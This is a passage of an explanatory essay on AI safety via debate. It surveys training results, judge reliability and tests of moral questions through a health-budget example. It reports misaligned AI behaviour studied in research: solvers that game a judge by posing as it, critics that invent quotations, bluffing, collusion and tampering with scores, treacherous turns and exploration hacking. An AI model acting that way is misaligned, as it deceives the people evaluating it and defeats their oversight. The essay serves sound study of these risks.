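Unlike amplification, debate has a winner in every game, but the result shows only which side this judge preferred. Suppose the judge model gives Alice a 70% chance of winning if she corrects the drop-out figure for programme B, and an 80% chance if she tells a moving story about one patient who needs programme A. The story would win more often, so training would make Alice more likely to tell it. Bob can object that one patient's story does not show which programme is better. If the objection lowers Alice's chance to 50%, correcting the figure is the better choice. If it lowers her chance only to 75%, she will keep telling the story, and Bob will probably learn to tell one too. Self-play reinforces whatever wins with a particular judge, which may include judge hacking.

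A stronger search would not correct a biased verdict. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains that search improves a program's choices only if the forecasts it relies on are accurate enough. If those forecasts accurately predict a biased verdict, a stronger search is better at finding arguments that appeal to the bias.

AlphaGo Zero also had a simple way to measure progress. In the training process that Silver and colleagues describe, a new version of the network replaced the current best one only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games. In Go, passing this test means the new version plays better. Debaters could take the same test, but passing it would show only that the new version wins more often with the judge model. The win rate would not show whether it had found better arguments or learned more about the judge's weaknesses.

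Silver and colleagues' comparison with human play gives another reason for caution. They trained a second network to predict human experts' moves. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it within 24 hours of training. Because AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, it wasn't limited to human play. Debaters can similarly go beyond human arguments, but the judge model, like the weaker Go network, has to predict people, and it will also have to assess arguments that no person has made before.

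Debate training may be unstable even though self-play succeeded in Go. AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the swings and forgetting that earlier researchers had warned about, but Irving and colleagues know of no theory that explains why self-play should settle on optimal play. They describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, after which a debater can win by lying again. Practising against a mixture of older versions sometimes prevents this.

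Debaters will also fall short of optimal play. This hardly matters in Go, where a program can make mistakes and still beat every human. In debate, slightly imperfect play might be dishonest even if perfect play were honest. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters near the optimum would sometimes miss an argument but not deliberately mislead the judge, though they admit this is "far from a solid argument".

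Debate also has far more possible moves than Go. A Go player never has more than 362 options, counting a pass. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, and even if almost all are nonsense, a search can try only a tiny fraction of the rest. In both games, the players see every move but not each other's reasoning. Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater access to the other's internal activity from earlier turns, which they think would make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute.

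AlexMennen (2018) argues in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* that a Go program can be capable without having good aims, although people often say that the two aren't separate questions in Go because the only measure of success is how often the program wins. If the network overrates some bad positions, the search will skilfully steer the game towards them, so the program in effect optimizes for something other than winning. AlphaGo Zero corrects these mistakes because it goes on to lose from the overrated positions, and its forecasts for them fall.

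Mennen applies the same test to amplification. Distillation will always copy the model's aims imperfectly, so he thinks the important thing is that the next round of amplification can repair the damage. For ethical questions, people have to make the repair. If the judge model wrongly predicts that people will reject an argument about disabled patients, new human verdicts can reveal the error. But if people undervalue those patients' lives, their verdicts will confirm the prediction, and training will treat the mistake as correct.

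## Training language models to debate: results and training failures

A debater's win rate measures only what its judge prefers. To test whether debate training also produces more accurate answers, researchers have trained language models to debate reading comprehension and mathematics questions, where they can compare each verdict with an answer key.

### Early results on reading comprehension

The AI company Anthropic described an early attempt at debate in 2023 with its model Claude 2. Two debaters read a passage that the judge could not see, and each argued for one of two answers to a question about it. They could quote the passage freely, and a program checked that each quotation came from it. Models in Anthropic's earlier experiments had failed to engage with their opponents' points, so in this version neither debater saw the other's argument.

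Anthropic trained the judge at the same time by showing it the correct answers. After 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. Verdicts did not clearly become more accurate as the debaters grew stronger, so most of the improvement seems to come from the judge's training. The health authority could not train a judge this way, because nobody has a correct answer to show it for the choice between programmes A and B.

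In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported a gain from training the debaters alone. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that had learned from people's verdicts on earlier debates. The debater was a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B. At each turn it wrote two speeches for the same side, and the researchers continued the debate from each one to see how confident the judge would be in that side at the end. Training then moved the model towards the better speech, using this target:

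P(speech 1 is better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−7 × (r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the judge's final confidence after each speech. The target is 67% if they are 60% and 50%, and 89% if they are 80% and 50%, so the model learns a stronger preference when a speech makes a bigger difference to the verdict.

Before self-play, the debater won 31% of its debates against other versions of itself. Afterwards it won 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The researchers also trained a consultant, a model that argues for one answer without an opponent. It became more convincing too, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

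After training, the debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. The consultant quoted less, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. Much of what the consultant had learned worked only on the judge it had trained with. When the researchers used a different judge, the debaters' ranking by win rate barely changed (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51.

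Refutation, which is meant to be the point of debate, added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading arguments by two consultants who had never seen each other's. Single-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, worked as well as two-turn debates. Most of the benefit came from seeing the evidence for both answers side by side. In the health budget debate, by contrast, the judge would have missed the drop-out problem and the contract if neither side had answered the other.

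### Training against a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that laboratories rely heavily on expert labels and on ratings from another model for open-ended tasks. The second approach, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is cheap enough to use at scale and is used in safety training, where there is often no answer key. But the model being trained learns to exploit the judge model's consistent errors.

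*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether an opponent reduces this problem. The researchers trained a model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The model wrote a solution, and a copy of it wrote a critique. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes favoured the solution, for example, the solver scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge never changed, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

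| What the solver trained on | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on verdicts and training on correct answers. This was a gain of only two percentage points, but training with and without a critic differed much more after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the solver's score kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or as its opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. This is a large advantage when there is no answer key,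 because developers can't tell when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the verdicts match the answer key perfectly and 0 if they carry no information about it. A judge can score well on ordinary accuracy without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a judge that accepts 72 out of 75 right answers and 24 out of 25 wrong ones agrees with the answer key 73% of the time, but its coefficient is 0 because it accepts 96% of both kinds. The coefficient fell steadily during training without a critic, but held up for much longer with one.

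These results depended on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The limit fixed this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will normally learn to exploit the judge during training unless the rules prevent it.

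Kenton and colleagues contrast their study with a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which solutions became more accurate even as the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The starting model could already solve most of those problems, and they suspect that this led the other team to weaken it by limiting how long it could reason. Even so, the experiment shows that answers can improve while verdicts get worse. Developers working on a moral question would see only the verdicts, so they could not tell this case from one in which the answers were also getting worse.

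### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic makes a judge's verdicts more accurate. Without training any models, they paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and let the critic agree with solutions it assessed as right. The critic helped in three of the five pairings, lowering the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Debate made no difference where neither condition held.

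Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems and found that the judge also needs a certain level of ability for debate to help. Carro and colleagues found that the effect of debate can depend on which model is the judge. In one setting, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance.

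These conditions are difficult to check for moral questions. Developers cannot measure whether the critic recognises good moral answers better than the judge does unless they already know which answers are good. A judge can test an objection to a computer program by working through an example, but to test the objection that programme B is unfair to its district, the judge must first decide what fairness requires.

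It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. The research group Arcadia Alignment studied this in 2026 without retraining any model. For each problem, it generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and asked a judge to score every pair. It then imitated training by drawing n solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeping the one with the best score. If the solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the chance of keeping the one ranked k is:

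P(k) = (k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being chosen if n is 1 and an 18% chance if n is 10. Selecting critiques the same way makes the critic stronger without changing the solver. Arcadia Alignment tried this on 28 problems in programming, logic and formal proof. Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate, but selecting the most damaging critiques did not significantly improve accuracy further.

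Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their preliminary runs, critics that did not train alongside the solver worked no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. The two findings may be compatible, because a long training run gives the solver far more chances to find a fixed critic's blind spots than picking the best of ten attempts does. Arcadia Alignment itself suggests that a stronger critic might help only once the solver starts exploiting the weaker one.

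Even a critic that can identify the correct verdict may not be able to convince a judge of it. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have tended to keep its initial verdict.

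### From mathematics to moral questions

Kenton and colleagues warn that results in mathematics may not carry over to value judgements, because a judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible or flattering one. Some of the behaviour they saw in mathematics already suggests where this difficulty would arise.

Their critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. It could gain only by lowering the solver's score. It tended to complain about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These complaints seldom won a majority of the eight votes, but they sometimes won one or two. Moral questions give a critic far more ambiguities to raise. In a debate about the health budget, it could always ask what counts as a benefit, or whether "fair"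 means equal treatment or equal results. The judge would have to decide which of these questions were essential and which only wasted time.

In preliminary experiments, allowing debates to end in a draw did not help either; they did no better than training without a critic. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a successful argument that a question is open, which is different from a draw, but the result is still a reason to test their rule before relying on it.

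When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver on only a fifth of the problems, its ability to exploit the judge's weaknesses carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If the same is true of ethics, a model that learns from a few health debates that the judge responds to moving stories about individuals could start telling such stories in debates about prisons or pensions.

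### Cycles and unequal debaters

Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which honest debaters forget how to expose lies and one of them goes back to lying. The overall win rate might not reveal this, since it can stay level while both sides change. To detect the cycle, developers would have to keep testing whether the current critic still catches lies that earlier critics could catch.

Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles by matching each version of the solver against critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in training, and vice versa. Both sides improved at first. After about 40% of training, the win rates were fairly stable, with no clear cycling. Their design may have helped, because the critic's job was always to attack. In the original game, both debaters can choose the honest answer, which would give them less to attack and so less practice at attacking.

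Differences in strength between debaters are a more immediate problem. Anthropic found that judges became much less accurate when one debater was stronger than the other. Even two copies of the same model can be unequal if one role is easier, as the critic's dominance in the DeepMind runs shows. The sign of an imbalance is that one role, or whoever speaks first, wins far more often than the quality of the answers would justify. Besides changing the order of turns, Irving and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from Go, which gives the second player 6.5 extra points to make up for moving later. This works only if the judge can give a score instead of just naming a winner.

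Adding a turn can also partly compensate for a weak judge. Kenton and colleagues prevented the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. A single critique then no longer kept the verdicts reliable. When the solver could reply to the critique, it became nearly as accurate as it had been when trained with the stronger judge.

### Gambling and collusion

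If debaters are rewarded only for winning, a debater who is losing has a reason to gamble, much as a Go player who is behind may start a large, risky fight. Irving and colleagues expect some of these gambles to be useful, such as searching for a subtle argument that might win the debate. Others would be lies told in the hope that nobody notices.

The critic facing the weakened judge behaved much like this. It invented quotations, used capital letters for emphasis and claimed that the solver had misread the question. When the solver could reply, it also used capitals and made accusations. More false statements from the losing side, especially late in a debate, are therefore a sign of gambling.

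Irving and colleagues propose scoring debates on a scale from −1 to 1. This discourages bluffing only if the judge penalises an exposed bluff more heavily than an honest defeat. Suppose a debater with a close case can concede and score −0.2, or bluff with a 10% chance of scoring 1. If a failed bluff scores −1, bluffing averages −0.8 and conceding is better. If a failed bluff also scores −0.2, bluffing averages −0.08 and becomes the better choice.

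Debaters could also collude. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both sides whenever both are honest, but nobody can define honesty precisely enough to reward it, so the debaters might learn to tell matching lies. A zero-sum game removes this incentive, but a very capable model could still tamper with the software so that both sides always win. The scores would then no longer add up to a fixed total, which is easy to check unless the model can also alter the records.

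Collusion with the judge model would be harder to notice, because the debaters' scores would still add up correctly. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider a judge model that deliberately misrepresents human judgement, perhaps to help the system in training. This would show up as a growing gap between the judge model's verdicts and those of people who read the same debates. The evidence is less clear for moral questions, since people also disagree with each other. Developers would need several people to judge each debate to compare the gap with the ordinary level of disagreement.

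### Arguing well while holding other aims

A model could also debate honestly throughout training because it expects to benefit later. Irving and colleagues mention a possible "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well until its first successful attempt at manipulation frees it from control. They describe two protections. Debaters may stay honest throughout training, or debate may work well enough to correct a sudden, large deception. If only the first protection holds, good results during training are little evidence of what would happen after such an attempt.

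In a subtler version, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking, a model avoids trying certain arguments so that training never reinforces them. Suppose a debater knows a strong argument for giving more weight to disabled patients but has aims that this argument would hinder. If neither copy of the model ever uses the argument, the judge never hears it, win rates settle, and training appears complete.

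Developers could look for hidden arguments by freezing one debater and continuing to train its opponent. If the frozen debater's score hardly falls, there were probably few strong replies left to find. They could also generate many arguments with a model they trust and check whether the debater missed any it should have found. Neither test is conclusive, since the opponent may be holding back too. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew very little about how serious this problem was or how to prevent it.

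Kenton and colleagues tested a mild form of misalignment by instructing the solver to give wrong answers. At first it gave them, and sometimes revealed that it was supposed to be wrong. As training went on, it stopped following the instruction and became about as accurate as a solver with normal instructions. Training to win debates evidently influenced it more than the prompt did. But this model had no aims of its own to protect. A model with such aims might also give correct answers during training, and its solutions would look the same.

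### What a safety case would have to show

Buhl and colleagues, who include Irving, worked out what else would have to be true before developers could trust a system because it debates well. They did this by outlining a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI agent that does research in an isolated data centre. It works for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a paper and starts again from scratch. The argument has four main claims:

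1. Training has brought the debaters close to optimal play.
2. Close to optimal play, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a set limit while the system is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Stable win rates only partly support the first claim. They show that the debaters have stopped improving against each other, but this may be only because neither has found a better strategy. The DeepMind debaters levelled off below the accuracy the same model reached when trained on correct answers, so the model was capable of better solutions.

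For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that explores every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge to decide each line. Debate has to reach the same results with far less work, and the full process has to be right. For the full process to be right, people's judgements must be free of serious systematic error, and the judge model must reproduce them faithfully. Prover-estimator debate, the protocol they had in mind, also requires that small changes in how likely each step is don't change the result. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou have since trained language models on that protocol, using reasoning tasks with checkable answers.

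Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgements, which would rule out the choice between programmes A and B. They expect moral and emotional biases to matter less in AI research, but still think that obtaining good human judgements will be among the hardest parts of the argument. In mathematics, researchers can compare those judgements with the right answers. Elsewhere, they can check whether people fall for known biases, but people may also have biases that nobody has identified.

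The third claim depends on continuing to train the system while people use it. Debates would check every answer or action, and the results would regularly update the model, so that the pressure to be accurate stays constant. This works only if errors do little harm before developers discover them. If an error leads a hospital to close a clinic, for example, reopening it later won't help the patients who needed it in the meantime.

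For the fourth claim, suppose the research agent takes 100 actions, each with a 1% chance of being harmful, and sabotaging the research would take at least ten harmful actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of reaching ten is less than one in a million. Buhl and colleagues point out that the calculation fails if errors can accumulate across runs, which is why the data centre starts afresh each time. Starting afresh would not remove a moral bias from the model. If an AI adviser on health budgets undervalues disabled patients, it will make the same mistake in every decision that affects them, and a low average error rate across all its decisions would hide this.

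Buhl and colleagues concluded that their argument was not strong with the techniques of 2025. The DeepMind results have since strengthened the evidence that debate can keep a judge reliable during training, at least in mathematics. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases of this kind more broadly. It argues that work on AI alignment rarely pays enough attention to how people will reduce hazards throughout a system's life, which safety cases cover in industries with long experience of them. By that standard, a health authority would also need to know which patients a bad recommendation could harm, how anyone would notice, and who could reverse the decision in time.

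## Testing debate on moral and disputed questions

Researchers can measure how often debate leads to the right verdict only if they already know that verdict. The experiments on mathematics had an answer key, but nobody has one for the choice between programmes A and B. If a reliable key existed, developers could train a model on it directly and would not need debate. Experiments on moral questions therefore either use cases in which part of the answer is certain or measure something other than accuracy, such as which side persuades the judge.

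### When only part of the answer is certain

The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with around 5,000 résumés, randomly giving each a white-sounding or African American-sounding name. The name alone changed a résumé's chance of a reply. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell propose adding a few steps of debate before each such decision. Nobody knows whether a particular applicant deserves an interview, but most people agree that the name should make no difference.

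Suppose judges would interview 50% of applicants with one kind of name and 40% of equally qualified applicants with another kind. Some of those decisions must be wrong, although the test cannot show which ones or what the right rate would be. If the gap shrinks to 2 percentage points when judges read a debate first, debate has reduced a bias. The test has a partial ground truth, because researchers know how two answers should be related without knowing either answer.

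Irving and Askell think debate might help here because an objection based on a name could sound obviously racist once someone states it. But a debater could make the same objection by saying that the applicant would not fit in, and Irving and Askell warn that AI systems might learn to use coded racial language. Unlike the employers, the judges would also know they were in an experiment.

Experts can supply approximate answers to other questions. Irving and Askell suggest finding two specialists who agree about something in their field, having one of them argue for an answer they both reject, and asking a layperson to judge. They tried this with a question about how fast quantum computers could solve a standard logic problem, which had no proven answer. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia and was otherwise free to lie. Every judge identified the liar, though Irving and Askell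 offer the debate only as an illustration.

The specialists could also be experts in ethics. They might agree, for example, on when a doctor may break a patient's confidence, while a layperson would need to hear the reasons. A successful experiment would show that debate can pass on the specialists' shared view. If the specialists shared a prejudice, however, a debater who exposed it would be counted as the liar.

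Irving and Askell also suggest using questions on which psychologists have already measured people's biases. One such question offers a choice between a certain $2 and a gamble with a 40% chance of $1 and a 60% chance of $3. Researchers can generate endless variations and see whether debate makes people's choices more consistent. However, the gamble's average payout, $2.20, takes one line to calculate, which may leave the opponent little to argue about.

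### Criteria for a good test

Irving and Askell list seven requirements for a useful experiment. The choice between A and B meets several of them but fails the most basic one.

| Requirement | Reason | The choice between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers know the right answer | Otherwise they cannot score the verdict | Fails |
| The wrong answer is plausible | Otherwise even a poor judge would choose correctly | Both answers are plausible |
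| The debaters know more than the judge | Otherwise researchers could just ask the judge | True of the medicine, unclear for the values |
| A complete proof would not fit into the debate | Otherwise the opponent's replies would not matter | Passes |
| The judge can check some facts | Otherwise either side could say anything | Passes, for example on the drop-out rate |
| Nothing in a debater's manner gives away a lie | An AI system might lie without such signs | Depends on the format |
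| There are enough questions, judges and debaters | Otherwise chance could explain the result | Needs many similar cases |

Researchers would also like tests that target a known bias and resemble the questions people will ask AI systems. These aims conflict, especially in ethics. Almost everyone agrees that a court judge should refuse a bribe, but a debate about it would be too easy to reveal much. On harder questions the wrong answer is more plausible, but researchers are less sure which answer is wrong.

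The debaters' skill matters as much as the choice of question. Irving and Askell want to know whether the winning strategy is honest, and an experiment with inexperienced debaters could make honesty look like a stronger strategy than it is. For example, in their game about a hidden photograph, the judge could ask both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds. The honest player would win easily because people struggle to invent details that fast, though a language model might not struggle.

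They expect comparisons between formats to be more reliable than absolute accuracy figures, which may not hold for future systems. This helps with moral questions because researchers can find that one format halves the gap between names without knowing how many decisions were right under either format.

### Models arguing about moral dilemmas

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested debate on questions with no right answer to compare against. They pointed out that a debater assigned to defend a false statement is lying only if it believes the statement is false. So they measured what the models believed and compared how well they argued for and against those beliefs.

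The researchers started with 300 questions. Of these, 250 were moral scenarios, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a struggling student, and 50 were contentious questions of opinion. They asked four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and treated each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any for which at least one model's answer changed, which left 145. This made the measure of belief more reliable, but it probably also removed many of the hardest dilemmas.

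Before some debates, a model read a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to conflict with the model's belief, and chose which side to defend. For example, a model that put duty ahead of retribution would be told that the judge was vindictive and favoured vigilante justice. All four models abandoned their own position much more often with such a description than without one, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective and did not play the character described.

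Having an opponent did not reliably prevent this. The two OpenAI models switched sides more often in debates, while Claude and Gemini did so more often in consultancy, where they argued alone. This result supports the worry that an unpopular programme might have no defender if debaters choose their own answers. The models' instructions made winning the main objective, but debate training also rewards winning.

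The models then debated each other for three turns each, with about 200 words per turn. They were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the scale used for Go players. When the debaters took turns, o3 had a rating of 108 and Claude Sonnet 4 had 6, a gap that corresponds to o3 winning about 64% of their debates. The two had almost the same rating when each argued for its own beliefs. Claude fell behind because it did much worse when it argued against its beliefs.

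Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge may instead have favored one side of each question. When debaters took turns, the judge made 12 decisions on each question and chose the same side in 85.9% of them on average, whichever models were arguing. Random choices would produce about 61% agreement. The researchers suspect that the judge's own beliefs played a large part. Language models often share moral views, so a debater arguing for its own belief may often have been arguing for the judge's too. On some questions, one side is also easier to defend, such as refusing a bribe. A clearer test would use questions on which the debater and the judge disagree.

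The researchers also showed a version of GPT-5 pairs of arguments in which the same model had argued both for and against its own belief. GPT-5 generally rated the argument against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing insincerely may lead to more elaborate arguments, as lying can in people, but they are not sure that the comparison holds for AI. If it does, the judge's instructions matter a great deal, because asking who argued better could reward insincere arguments, while asking which programme the authority should fund could reward sincere ones.

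Even if models were clearly more persuasive when arguing for views they sincerely hold, that would not show that debate favours good moral answers. A model that sincerely gives too little weight to disabled patients' lives might be most persuasive when defending that view.

### The advantage of speaking second

When the debaters took turns, the judge also favoured the second speaker. Each pair of models held 290 debates, with each model speaking first in some and second in others. If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 debates and rarely more than 162. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker's total was well above what chance would explain. Only the debates between o3 and Gemini, which o3 won easily, showed no clear effect.

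When debaters take turns, the second speaker can answer the first speaker's latest argument and also has the last word, which the first speaker gets no chance to refute. The study's simultaneous format removes this advantage. It also lets researchers show the judge the two arguments in either order, which they cannot do when debaters take turns because the second speaker's replies would no longer make sense.

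Changing the speaking order is a good test of debate on moral questions because nobody thinks the order affects which programme is better. If the judge chooses programme A when Bob speaks first and programme B when Alice does, researchers can conclude, without a theory of fairness, that at least one verdict is wrong.

### Discussions without a judge

In other recent experiments, models discuss dilemmas without a judge picking a winner. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had pairs of models discuss who was in the wrong in a dilemma until they agreed or ran out of rounds. They usually agreed at once. In one pairing, however, Gemini changed its initial verdict in 41.2% of dilemmas and its opponent in only 0.6%, so agreement between these two models mainly shows which one changes its verdict more easily.

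*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compared models that discussed a moral scenario in a group with models that considered it alone. Each model rated how acceptable a decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. Group members gave their final ratings privately, so that they had no reason to go along with the others. The groups were more utilitarian, meaning more inclined to judge an action by its total benefit. In the health budget case, discussion might therefore push models towards programme B because it adds more life-years. Alice and Bob disagree about whether this would be an improvement.

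*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) gives the debaters different personas and examines how these affect moral decisions and persuasion. This could work like the résumé test. If the same argument about later years of life wins when one persona makes it and loses when another does, the judge is responding to the speaker.

A lasting change of mind in human participants doesn't show that their views have improved, because a bad argument could influence them as much as a good one. The two studies in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) examined whether models could shift people's moral inclinations, whether the shift lasted for weeks, and whether it affected their views on real policies. Such experiments measure influence, so researchers also need some evidence about which changes in view are improvements.

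### Human judges and disputed facts

The best evidence that debate helps people with strong opinions comes from factual questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each participant judged whether claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the participant could question both. In the comparison condition, a single copy argued for one side, which was right half the time.

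| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

Debate had a clear advantage over consultancy for mainstream judges, but for sceptics the advantage was small enough to be due to chance. Debate helped mainstream judges mainly by keeping them from abandoning right answers. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. When judges began with the right answer and the lone consultant argued against it, only 49.3% still had it at the end.

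Debate also made the judges' confidence more informative than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the result. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they did worse than if they had always said 50%.

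The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgements of climate claims and puts debate's advantage over consultancy at 4 to 10% across the two subjects. This is encouraging for questions where politics distorts people's view of the facts. The health budget includes some of these, such as whether treatment for drug addiction works. But the debaters most often persuaded judges by pointing to conflicting evidence and rarely used stories or appeals to empathy. A debate about whose later years matter more has less evidence to draw on, so debaters might rely on other methods. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) directly tests such rhetorical strategies on human judges.

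In the 2026 study of unfamiliar technologies by Carro and colleagues, debate improved people's accuracy and consultancy did not. The debate group had more room to improve because it started below the 50% expected from guessing, but it still finished about nine percentage points ahead of the consultancy group, at 57.6%. A separate group read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is similar to the main result but not clearly better than guessing in a sample of that size.

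The researchers say they left out moral questions because an experiment could show that debate changes people's moral views without showing that it improves their judgement. They plan a separate study using measures such as bias and fairness, which would make it more like the résumé test.

### Panels of judges

A group of judges may be more reliable than one. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of seven about 71%. But if each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of seven is right about 29% of the time. Irving and Askell raise this point, which comes from Condorcet's jury theorem, and ask whether people would do better by voting or by talking a question through.

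Some of the 507 human judgements in the 2026 study came from people who also discussed the debate in small groups. Carro and colleagues used these and other individual judgements to calculate how groups would have voted. Under majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighted voting, which gives more confident judges more influence, did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion did not improve accuracy once people had read the debate. It was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards.

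Weighted voting works on factual questions because confidence is a sign of knowledge. People who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. On a moral question, confidence may reflect only how strongly someone feels. Suppose Ana and Ben prefer programme A, with confidence of 40 and 45 out of 100, and Chloe prefers B, with confidence of 95. Weighted voting chooses B by 95 to 85. That would be sensible if Chloe had read the trial report more carefully, but less so if she had never doubted that total life-years are what matters.

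Debate had mixed effects on individual AI judges, and enlarging a panel from three judges to seven did not help. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. The copies had been prompted with opposing beliefs, and those in the minority usually gave in to the majority. In panels that did not have to agree, minority judges with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time.

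Panels did better when the judges were different models with different personas. With seven such judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The study cannot show whether the models or the personas made the difference. On a moral question without an answer key, a panel of identical models could reach a unanimous verdict through conformity alone, and the authority might mistake this for strong evidence. Recording each judge's view before any discussion would reveal the conformity.

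Choosing better judges might help more than adding judges. Irving and Askell compare the task to finding "superforecasters", people who consistently predict world events better than others. They suggest, among other methods, comparing judges' verdicts with those of people who have had more time to think. This suits ethics because the extra time approximates the reflection in their definition of a right answer. The health authority could ask a small group to study similar budget decisions for a month, then see which judges reach the same conclusions after reading a short debate. It would have to check that this did not just select people who already shared the group's politics.

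### A test for the health budget

The authority can test debate on its own question by changing one detail at a time. Some changes should not affect the verdict, while others should shift it only in a known direction, if at all.

| Change | What should happen to the verdict |
|---|---|
| Swap the labels A and B, or the speaking order | The same programme wins |
| State the gains in months instead of years | No change |
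| Change the patients' names or ethnic background, but not their forecasts | No change |
| Replace drug addiction with another illness that has the same forecasts and costs | No change |
| Tell the debaters that the judge dislikes one group of patients | No change |
| Raise programme B's drop-out rate from zero to 40% | No movement towards B |
| Raise B's gain from 30 years per patient to 40 | No movement towards A |
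| Let B treat 100 patients instead of 40, at the same cost | B wins |

The last three rows are essential. A judge who always chose A would pass the first five rows but fail the last, where B helps as many people as A and gives each of them more.

Varying B's gain also reveals how much the judges value later years. As before, w is the value of a later year compared with one of the first ten. Let y be the number of years each of B's 40 patients gains. Programme A is worth 1,000, so B is better if

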